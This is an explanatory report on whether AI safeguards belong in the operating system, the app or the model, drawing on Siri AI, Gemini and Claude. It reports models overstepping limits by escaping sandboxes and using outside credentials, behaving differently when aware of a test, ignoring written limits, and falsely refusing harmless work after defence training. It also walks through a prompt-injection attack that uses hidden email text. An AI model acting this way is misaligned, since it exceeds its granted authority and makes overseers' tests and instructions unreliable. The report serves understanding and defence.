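# Operating system or model: where responsibility for AI safety should sit

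## What the device, the store, the app and the model can each see and stop

An AI assistant is a program that answers a user's questions and can act for the user in apps or settings. Early phone assistants set alarms and read out reminders. Current ones can also search a person's mail and messages, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple announced such an assistant, Siri AI, in June (Apple, 2026) and released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system. Google's counterpart is Gemini. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes an early preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, in which the user holds down the power button and asks Gemini to order groceries or arrange a shared ride.

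Klosowski (2026) writes in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide from the digital-rights group EFF, that the new Siri is arguably better at finding things on a phone, but that this "comes at the cost of deeper access". An assistant that can read a bank letter and send an email can also email that letter to the wrong person, by mistake or because somebody tricked it. Engineers, regulators and courts disagree about where the protections against this belong. Some would put them in the operating system, where one rule covers every AI product on the device. Others would put them in the AI model or the app that uses it, where there is more information about what the user is asking for. Still others would divide the protections among these layers.

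### Four places for a safeguard

The device's operating system starts programs, holds files and controls parts such as the microphone. Apple runs iOS, and Google runs Android, which Samsung and other manufacturers adapt for their own phones. The app store distributes software to the device, and its operator can reject an app or remove it later. Apple and Google also run the main stores, so "platform" can mean an operating system, its store and the company behind both. Each app has its own developer, which might be a bank, a two-person team or Apple. The assistant also relies on a model, the trained AI system that turns a request into an answer or a plan. A provider such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model and usually runs the larger versions on servers.

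A platform safeguard applies to any software on the device, whichever model that software uses. A model safeguard is a behavior the provider trains into the model, such as refusing a request, or a check it runs on the model's inputs and outputs, such as a filter. An app safeguard is one that an app's maker builds for that app's users and purpose.

As Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) explains, a language model only takes in text and puts out text. Some of the output is a "tool call", a structured request for other software to do something, such as fetch a web page. A separate layer picks up the request, runs the software and returns the result. So a model can only request that an email be sent, and someone else's code can stop the request before the email goes out.

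### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks their phone's assistant to send last month's payslips to their accountant. The assistant searches the mailbox for the payslips and the accountant's address. One result is a message from a stranger, disguised as a payroll newsletter. In white text on a white background, the stranger has written that the accountant has a new address, which is actually the stranger's own, and that payslips should go there.

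This is a prompt injection, which is text hidden in a message, page or file that an assistant mistakes for its user's instructions. Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that text from an email can reach the model in the same stream as the user's own words, so the software may treat it as a command. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the assistant has legitimate access to the mail. Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together expose an assistant: it can read private data, it takes in untrusted content and it can transmit information. The payslip errand requires all three conditions.

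Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for app developers, sorts these attacks by what the attacker changes. In "action poisoning", the attacker changes the action itself, so that when the user asks for a summary of an email, the assistant opens a malicious web page whose address contains the email's text. In "data poisoning", the assistant takes the right action but the attacker alters a detail, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. The payslip case is data poisoning, which is harder to block with a rule. A rule against opening web pages during a summary would stop the first attack, but no such rule is available when the user really did ask for an email with payslips attached.

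The app store reviewed the mail app long before any of this happened. Its reviewers had the app, a declaration of the data it uses and the developer's name, and they could have kept a malicious mail app off the phone. But neither the mail app nor the assistant is malicious. The store's operator can't see the request, the inbox or the hidden line. At most, it could later remove an assistant that repeatedly fails against such attacks, if somebody reports the failures.

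When the assistant opens the mailbox, the operating system checks whether it has permission, meaning that the system has granted it access to that resource or action. On Android, apps can offer functions such as searching emails or creating a calendar event, and Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that an assistant must hold a particular permission before it can find or run them. Without that permission, the assistant can't use the function, however well the stranger worded the hidden line. With it, the assistant chooses the function and fills in the details, including the recipient. The operating system can see which program is requesting which action and whether the phone is unlocked, and it can refuse the action. From this information, it can't tell whether the email is going to an accountant or a thief, and the permission to send mail covers both.

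Least privilege is a long-standing security rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Applied strictly, it would let the assistant read the payslip files and send one message to one address, so the stranger would get nothing. That permission is hard to write because someone has to turn "my accountant" into an address before the assistant reads the poisoned inbox. If the model takes the address from the inbox, the attacker could plant a false one there. The system could instead use a contact card the user filled in last year, or ask the user.

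A confirmation asks the user to approve a particular action before it takes effect. According to Apple's talk, iOS assesses the risk of an action and asks for confirmation when the risk looks high. Google designed Gemini to alert users before sensitive steps such as a purchase, according to McCullough. Only the user knows who the accountant is, so a confirmation that shows the stranger's address lets the user stop the action, if they read it.

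If the user taps "yes" without looking, the mail app receives an instruction to send a message, with a recipient and some attachments. The app also has the history of the user's correspondence, which the operating system normally lacks. If the user has written to the accountant forty times but never to this address, the app can hold the message and show a warning. Its maker might also have caught the hostile email on arrival, as spam filters do. But the app can't see the conversation between the user and the assistant, and a call the model made under the stranger's influence looks the same as one it made properly. A new address is also weak evidence of an attack, because accountants sometimes change theirs. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on the company's developer forum, points out that on the iPhone the developer can also configure when an action requires confirmation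 or an unlocked phone. It is hard to say whether that protection belongs to the app or to the platform.

Only the model receives the user's sentence and the hidden line together and can compare what they mean. A well-trained model may treat a payroll newsletter as an odd source for news of an accountant's move, and ignore the line or ask the user about it. The provider can also filter incoming text for disguised instructions. But the model has no reliable mark of who wrote each piece of text, though the app or the platform can wrap outside text in tags that label it as untrusted. Engineers call this technique spotlighting, and Apple's talk warns that an attacker can word the injection to cancel the tags. The attacker is also trying to distort the same judgement the model uses to catch the attack, so if the attacker succeeds, any further check has to come from outside the model.

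Checks can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same case, such as requiring confirmation for every message to an address outside the contacts list. A probabilistic safeguard is a learned judgement, such as a classifier or a model's refusal, that is right only some of the time. Apple's talk advises developers to start with deterministic safeguards because their guarantees are easier to audit, and describes a solution to prompt injection as a matter of active research. A deterministic safeguard can still be wrong. The contacts rule interrupts the user for every new plumber, and it lets the payslips through if the stranger is on the contacts list. But its failures are predictable, unlike a classifier's. Platforms mostly use fixed rules and models mostly use judgement, though a platform can run a classifier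 and a provider can put a fixed rule on a model's output.

### Who built, tuned and runs Siri AI

In the payslip story each layer has a separate owner, but on real phones the owners overlap. In January 2026 Google and Apple said in a joint statement that the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Siri, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple later described a family of five models, custom-built in collaboration with Google, that shared an initial foundation before Apple specialised them. Apple's work included the steps that shape a model's behaviour: further training on examples and by reinforcement learning, guardrail models for particular languages, and tests in which native speakers tried to provoke bad output.

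| Part of Siri AI | Who built it | Who tuned it | Where it runs, and who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced (3 and 20 billion parameters) | Apple with Google | Apple | The user's device, under Apple's operating system |
| AFM 3 Cloud, and the image model ADM 3 Cloud | Apple with Google | Apple | Apple's servers, on Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and use of tools | Apple with Google | Apple | Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA chips, under Apple's software |
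| The orchestrator, which links the models to the phone's search index and to actions in apps | Apple | Apple | The user's device |
| The actions themselves | Each app's developer | Each app's developer | The app |

Google owns the machines that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model for the hardest requests, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software on them and that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. If that holds, Google's computers may process the payslip request without Google being able to learn anything about it or stop it. Sullivan noted in June that the assurance rested largely on Apple's word until outsiders could inspect the arrangement.

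It is less clear how much of Gemini is inside the models. Sullivan relays a Bloomberg report that the largest one derives from a Gemini version with about 1.2 trillion parameters, for which Apple pays about $1 billion a year. According to All Things How, a weaker source, Apple refined the other four with the outputs of Gemini models. "Based on" could cover either method, and the difference would matter after an accident. If Siri AI obeys the hidden line because of a weakness that came with Gemini, then Google introduced the weakness, and Apple had the chance to train it out before putting the result on the phone.

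Google uses the name "Gemini" for both its models and its assistant, which adds to the confusion. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) stresses that Siri and Google's assistant are entirely separate. According to Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*, Apple has clarified that iOS 27 does not directly use Gemini apps or Google's client-side code. So the protections Google builds into its own assistant app do not come with the model.

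On Android, Google supplies the operating system, the main store, the model and the system assistant, while another firm, such as Samsung, may make the phone. According to McCullough, Google is also developing a way for assistants to operate an app's ordinary screens without any work from the app's developer. An assistant may then tap through warnings that the developer designed for a person to read.

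Users can also install rival assistants, but these rarely get the same access. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, rates Siri AI's models below the competition but says it has an advantage no other company can match because it comes with the device, holds personal context and can act in the apps people already use. As of May 2026, Google let only a limited number of apps and system assistants make full use of Android's new way of accessing apps. An EU order of July 2026 requires Google to open Android further to rivals.

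On the iPhone, the model may become replaceable. Users can already switch from Siri to ChatGPT inside the Siri app (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported on private code in iOS 27 that would let Anthropic's Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way. According to Nicolas (2026, *Siri-Unterbau*), the code would even let an app replace the server model that Siri AI uses, although Apple had not opened it to the public by mid-September. A user who changes models also changes model safeguards, perhaps without knowing it, while the platform safeguards stay the same.

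### Three meanings of "responsibility"

Say the payslips do reach the stranger, who uses them to take out a loan in the user's name. Being responsible could mean having been able to prevent this, and nearly everyone was able to a little. Apple or Google could have asked the user to confirm, the mail app's maker could have warned about the unfamiliar address, the model's provider could have trained it better, and the user could have read what was on the screen. The store's operator could have done very little.

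Asking who is responsible could also mean asking who had a duty to prevent the harm. Duties come from statutes, contracts, court decisions and store rules, and being able to prevent harm does not by itself create one. A passer-by who could have shouted at a burglar usually has no duty to the householder. The question could also mean who pays. The user bears the loss unless a law, contract or refund policy shifts it to someone else.

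The party that could prevent a harm, the party with a legal duty to prevent it and the party that pays for it are often different. An insurer pays for fires it could not have prevented. The developer of a small mail app may have a legal duty to protect its users' data, yet know less than anyone about what the assistant was doing. Google could perhaps have trained the underlying model to resist the hidden line, but it has no contract with the iPhone's owner about Siri and might never have to pay anything.

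The dispute over whether AI safety belongs in the operating system or in the model is about how far the ability to prevent harm, the duty to prevent it and the obligation to pay for it should fall on the same party. Putting all three on one party is attractive because a company that pays for a harm has a reason to prevent it, and it seems unfair to charge a company that could not have prevented it. But giving a platform a duty to police assistants also gives it a reason, and an excuse, to keep out its competitors' assistants, and a company that must pay for whatever any model does on its devices may decide to let all of them do less.

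## The case for safeguards in the model and the app

The email containing the payslips was ordinary in its wording and did harm because it went to a stranger. In many other cases, the words or images an AI produces are themselves harmful. A chatbot may encourage a suicidal teenager, or an image generator may produce a sexual picture of a child. An operating system treats a suicide note and a shopping list the same way, as text that a permitted app displays. People who want safeguards in the model and the app usually argue from cases like these.

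### How the safeguards work

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text, and the provider can remove some material, such as working attack code, before training begins. Usually another program scores each document for such material and drops those above a threshold. The model then can't repeat the removed text from its training, but it may still work out the same information from general knowledge, or find it on a web page if the app gives it a search tool. Much of the material also has legitimate uses, and a model trained without examples of security flaws will be bad at fixing them.

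In refusal training, which comes later, people or other models grade answers to thousands of requests, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. If the graders prefer a refusal whenever somebody asks how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse similar requests, including many that weren't in the training set. The knowledge stays in the model, and which requests count as similar depends on what the training happened to teach, so users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals.

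A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the request or the answer and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a day and one in ten thousand is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

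Anthropic sells one model under two names with different classifiers around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, along with high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system to find its weak points. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether that is true, because a laxer classifier would also block fewer requests.

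Safeguards also hinder harmless users. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic concedes that its classifiers will continue to block some benign requests, because it chose a wider safety margin as the model got better at hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) found that this lowered performance in Anthropic's own results, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test whose tasks involved no hacking.

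An app's maker controls the model's behavior mostly through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the app places before every conversation. A bank might tell the model to discuss only the customer's accounts and to pass any dispute to staff. Writing a system prompt takes no machine learning, so even a two-person team can do it. But the model follows these instructions only as reliably as its training allows, and it may follow bad ones too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often obeyed system prompts telling it to assert falsehoods.

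Age rules and crisis responses sit largely outside the model. An app can ask for a date of birth, estimate the user's age from how they write, or rely on an age signal, which is a statement of the user's age band that the device or store passes to it. It can then, for example, switch off romantic role-play for anyone under 18. For a crisis, the app's maker needs a way to detect one, such as a classifier for signs of suicidal intent, and a fixed procedure that stops the role-play, shows a helpline number for the user's country, and perhaps offers a conversation with a person. Most of the errors will come from the detection, because it is probabilistic while the procedure is deterministic. Somebody who writes "I'm so tired of all this" may be talking about their commute. A companion app with three weeks of worsening messages can judge that better than a model that receives only the latest one.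 A mother sued one such companion app, Character.AI, over her son's death.

### Four premises

The case has four premises. First, many AI harms lie in the meaning of words or images. Second, only the model and the app have access to that meaning. Third, one fix in a model reaches every device that uses it. Fourth, app makers know their users and what the app is for. If all four are true, a safeguard in the operating system has to assess content without interpreting it and without information about why anyone wanted it, and each platform has to repeat the work for its own devices.

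Part of the argument about fixes is that a model can be fixed faster than an operating system. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight, and users on an iPhone, a Samsung phone and a ten-year-old laptop all get the new version at once. An operating-system update has to reach each device, and manufacturers stop updating old phones that people still use.

Tews (2026) places responsibility mainly on app makers. *Parents Over Platforms*, an article on children's online safety for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against making phones and app stores responsible for checking ages. Its central distinction is that "operating systems are distribution channels, while applications are experiences". A teenager might download a messaging app, a short-video app with algorithmic recommendations, a fitness tracker and a food-ordering app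 from the same store, yet the risks of these apps differ enormously.

The app store can check a user's age once, at download. After that, the developer decides what the video app recommends, how aggressively it sends notifications and what it does with user data, and can change any of this in an update. The same app may also run on a games console or smart TV, where a phone's age check has no effect. Tews concludes that a broad rule for operating systems would needlessly burden the restaurant app and give parents a false sense of security about the video app.

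Much of this carries over to AI. A homework tutor and a companion chatbot can come from the same store and run on the same model, yet pose very different risks to a fourteen-year-old. Tews's claim that incentives align once developers are responsible is less convincing. A developer that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to keep a risky feature unless somebody enforces that responsibility. The distinction between channel and experience is also less clear when the app is the phone's own assistant. Apple designed how Siri AI talks and what it offers to do. On Tews's principle, Apple should have an app maker's responsibilities for Siri as well as any it has as the platform's owner.

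### What the model isn't told

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the whole approach in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that a model lacks the information it needs to judge misuse, because whoever misuses it can withhold the context.

The essay's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the criminal never shows the model. Developers could therefore make a model refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times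 as much as false ones, so a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. Most questions a would-be bioweapons attacker asks are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of helping no attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor restrict the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. Even within misuse they name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it in a correction after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the subject consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

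In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with several of their points but rejecting their general rule. O'Keefe thought that some protections make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted part of this modest claim by writing that aligning models isn't useless. The remaining disagreement is about how often the model is the right place for safeguards, and the correction about nudes suggests how to decide. A model that can't tell good uses from bad can still refuse the whole category, and whether it should depends on how much harm that prevents and how much legitimate use it blocks.

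That calculation has changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor could write that information about pathogens was readily available on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace rare experts. Refusing therefore prevents more harm than it used to. Fable's classifiers now block most biology research, which is close to the blanket refusal the essay described. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a model can't tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. Anthropic now vets organisations itself, using an application form to get the context the model lacks, and gives those that pass a version with looser classifiers.

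Their preferred defences also sit mostly outside the operating system. They recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses against phishing. These are mostly part of mail services and browsers. They think a provider can catch misuse more easily by reviewing an account's hundreds of past queries than by judging each query as it arrives. The provider of a closed model, one that users can reach only through the provider's servers, has that record, but the phone's maker usually doesn't.

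Many harms do lie in meaning, and a model can recognise content such as encouragement to suicide with little information about the user's purpose. But the claim that only the model and the app have access to meaning is too strong. Apple and Google can read what is on the screen when their assistants need it, and the model often has the text without the user's purpose. An app can supply some of that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model lacks the information to tell whether a task is somebody's homework, but the maker of an app that a school gives its pupils can be fairly sure that it is. The premise about app makers is therefore strongest for narrow apps and much weaker for a general assistant, whose purpose can change with each request.

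### Protections that travel with a model

The location of a fix determines whether it reaches every device. Anthropic tests how its models behave in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit the files, tools and networks an AI system can reach. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

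Later that month Anthropic published results from more than 1,700 scenarios. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the misuse rate as 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the latest models. These figures are lower than the earlier pair, perhaps because they count only cases in which the model could not reasonably have inferred that it had permission. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

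Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to finished products, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The improvement must therefore be in the model. Anthropic had similarly expected Fable 5 to behave about as well as Mythos 5 because the two were the same underlying model. A company that builds an assistant on the newer model should get the better behaviour without writing any code for it, whether the assistant runs on Android, Windows or a web page.

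The 3.1% rate may not hold in later versions of the model or in other situations. 杨 writes that Anthropic's researchers don't fully know what caused the improvement, though they suspect that training on respecting boundaries contributed. A provider that doesn't know which part of the training helped can't promise that the next version will keep the benefit. The rate also depends heavily on the situation. In a different set of tests, which recreated real incidents, the improvement was large but the remaining rate was still alarming. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33% with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

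The model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These transcripts came from a general audit of behaviour, not from the sandbox tests. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the 3.1% figure for it.

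The most useful result for app makers is that plain instructions in the system prompt cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, as 杨 relays. The instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three in place, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. With these protections, Mythos 5 did better than the newest models did without them. Anthropic cautions that these rates come from an artificial setting and that none of these measures replaces a properly configured sandbox. Some engineers go further and hold that no training can make a model's actions safe, which is a main argument for putting safeguards in the operating system.

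### When others can retrain the model

Fable's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, not inside the model. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic keeps its weights private. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so any lasting protection had to be in the weights themselves.

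Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new training would have added about 57 points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than ten.

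The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so leaving material out of the new training would not erase what K3 had already learned. Second, exploiting a flaw draws on the same skill as repairing one, so Moonshot's effort to make the model much better at programming also gave it some ability to attack software.

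Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, a narrower goal than making a model that can't hack. Narayanan and Kapoor call the relevant quantity marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The released Kimi is below that score and the uncut version would have been above it, so the cuts worked by this standard. But they would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download DeepSeek's model instead.

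Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, as Constantin notes, and those people can train it further. Refusals are easier to undo than data removal, because the model still has the knowledge and further training on compliant answers can change its behaviour. To restore removed knowledge, somebody has to collect the material and train a model of nearly three trillion parameters on it, which requires a lot of expensive hardware. Judging by Moonshot's uncut version, they would gain roughly another nine or ten points on the test, or possibly more if they trained the model for nothing else. Removing data therefore raises the cost of misuse for people with small budgets but hardly affects a government. It also still has some effect when the model runs offline on a stranger's computer, where the provider's classifiers and records of past queries are no help.

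One fix therefore reaches every device only when a single company runs the model on its own servers. It doesn't automatically reach copies, and some of those belong to legitimate companies such as Apple, which developed the models behind Siri AI from a foundation it shared with Google. If Google trains a weakness out of Gemini, people who use Gemini through Google's servers will get the fix, but Siri's users will get it only if Apple adopts the repaired version or does equivalent work itself. iPhone owners have no easy way to find out whether Apple has done either.

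## The case for safeguards in the operating system

An operating system can limit the damage a faulty program does even if nobody fixes the fault. A torch app that turns out to be spyware still can't read the files of the banking app on the same phone, because the system gives it no way to reach them. People who want AI safeguards in the operating system propose treating an assistant the same way, with limits that hold whatever it tries to do.

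### How an operating system confines a program

The kernel is the core of an operating system and the only part with direct control of memory, storage and devices. The processor enforces this by running the kernel in a privileged mode, called ring 0, and ordinary programs in a restricted mode in which they can't operate the hardware directly. Each program also has its own area of memory, which the processor stops other programs from reading.

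To open a file, a program has to send the kernel a request. The kernel checks which account the program is running under, compares it with the access rules for that file, and either opens the file or returns an error. On a shared computer, this keeps one person out of another's documents. Phones apply the same idea to apps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Android, where each app has its own part of the phone's storage and can't freely access the rest. On company computers, administrators can further restrict which requests a program may make to the kernel. The kernel also keeps a log of what programs have done that those programs can't change, so an investigator can rely on it after a break-in.

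*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard for security checks that James Anderson set in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Programs must be unable to bypass or alter the check, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. Safety rules in a model's prompt fail all three requirements because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can prove what a neural network will do with them.

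### The argument from authority

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that developers have carried refusal training over from chatbots to assistants, where it doesn't work. With a chatbot, the harm is in the text, so a developer can collect examples of harmful text and train the model not to produce it. Each refusal then prevents some harm.

The text of a harmful action may look innocent. Li and Zhao give the example of "delete_user(7731)", a command an administrator might routinely issue. Whether it does harm depends on whether the user gave the assistant authority to delete that account, and whether the instruction came from the user or from text written by someone else. They write A for the authority the user granted and auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses. The action oversteps when auth(a) includes anything outside A.

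Proponents argue that the text a model handles shows neither which actions are authorised nor where an instruction came from. If so, no amount of training on text can teach a model to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. It will instead learn the wording that tends to accompany attacks. Something outside the model therefore has to keep a record of authorised actions, compare each proposed action with it, and then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

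Li and Zhao want least privilege to replace refusal as the basic safeguard, because an assistant can often do the same task with less access. The usual safety scores count only whether a model refused the attacks and did the harmless tasks, so an assistant that searches one folder for an email scores the same as one that searches the whole account. Li and Zhao would separately record whether an action does what the user wanted, whether it stays within A, and whether it is free of injected instructions.

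The division between text and action is too neat, because the harm in a text can also depend on missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, for example, is harmless without the malicious page behind its link. The model can also learn a good deal about what the user has allowed from a request such as "Send last month's payslips to my accountant". It mainly lacks a reliable sign of who wrote which words.

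The outside check has a similar difficulty, because it can only compare an action with the recorded grant. A grant to send email covers the stranger's address as well as the accountant's, so the check would let the payslips through. Li and Zhao list how to specify A as an open problem. Their argument gives a good reason to put the check where an attacker's words can't affect it, but a check there may still have too little information.

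### Three studies of models that misjudge or overstep

Li and Zhao support their view of training with three studies they wrote or co-wrote. The earliest, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examined two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, before and after two kinds of training against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. On one set of questions, Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time before StruQ training and 90% of the time after it. The trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time, so it had apparently learned to treat late text as suspicious. Plenty of honest text also arrives late, although the clue has some basis, since the stranger's line about the accountant comes after the user's request.

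The same researchers tested harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". Their headline result is that one such word raises false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but this figure compares how LakeraGuard, an external filter, performed on two different sets of prompts. When the researchers removed the words from the same prompts, LakeraGuard's refusals fell by only 11 points. The specially trained models refused at most about 12 points more often than the originals. LakeraGuard runs outside the model and still refused harmless prompts because of their wording, so moving a probabilistic safeguard outside the model doesn't remove this fault.

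Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave models with this kind of training 97 tasks that take several steps, such as office work and banking. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one model replied that it couldn't access files, though it had a tool for doing so. Models trained with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step in 47% to 77% of tasks, before reading anything an attacker could have written. The original models, without this training, failed about 3% of the time.

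The training also made some attacks more successful. When an attacker used a plausible pretext, the original Llama 3 complied 22% of the time and the StruQ version complied 78% of the time. But Li and Zhao built this set of attacks partly around cases where training backfires, so the percentages don't describe attacks in general. Their most dramatic figure, a rise in timeouts from 13% to 99%, compares the original Llama 3 with a trained Mistral, and the original Mistral already timed out on about half the tasks. A newer defence from Meta barely affected ordinary work (85.6% of tasks completed, against 86.6% for the original Llama 3), but it too made a model refuse fewer attacks.

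All these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, but Li and Zhao conclude that training on text can't make actions safe, and that an outside check would be a reason to remove defences from models. Anthropic's sandbox tests count against this, because its newer models used files or credentials from outside the sandbox far less often. Some training evidently teaches restraint, though nobody knows exactly how.

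The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without adding any defence training. Each task in email, shopping or file management had a narrow solution and a broader one. For instance, a model could count unread messages with a tool that required it to name the folder and the account, or with one that summarised the whole inbox and required neither. The broader tools were usually easier to use.

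The models first chose among "skills", packages of instructions for a type of task. Over 600 requests, they picked a broader skill than necessary, or gave no usable answer, between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time. The prompt never asked for the narrowest skill, so a model that picked a broader one for convenience broke no instruction. In another 1,543 requests, the prompt assigned a skill and stated its limits, such as a ban on modifying files. The models failed between 45.2% and 66.6% of the time.

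In this case the limits were in the text, and Li and colleagues conclude that models treat such limits as advice. This result fits badly with the theory that models overstep because the text omits the limits. It instead supports the argument that a model that has the information but doesn't reliably act on it needs an outside check as much as a model that lacks it.

But the failure rates probably overstate the problem. The scoring counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as a failure, so a redundant look-up counted the same as a forbidden deletion. Written limits can also have a large effect. Plain instructions did in Anthropic's sandbox tests, though they didn't stop every attempt. For a tool that can delete files or send payslips, the remaining attempts are reason enough to want a fixed rule as well.

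### What AI agents lack

*Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026 by a different group, at Nankai and Tsinghua universities, compares coding agents with operating systems. Coding agents are assistants that write and run software on a programmer's computer. They now manage files, start other programs and resume saved sessions, which are all jobs of an operating system. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in AI agents.

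| Label | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works much as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | The agent can do the job, but the safeguard relies on the model's cooperation or can be avoided by another route | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently, as when resuming a session restores its text but not its exact state | 14 |
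| Novel | Poses a problem that operating systems don't have, such as a computing resource that is also money | 9, all of which also have another label |

Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as limits on resources and logs that the agent can't alter. The total is a rough guide to danger at best, because it counts a missing debugger the same as a missing barrier between trusted and untrusted input. The researchers also assigned 84 of the 116 labels by analysing documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms on three products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and as a result changed two labels from missing to degraded.

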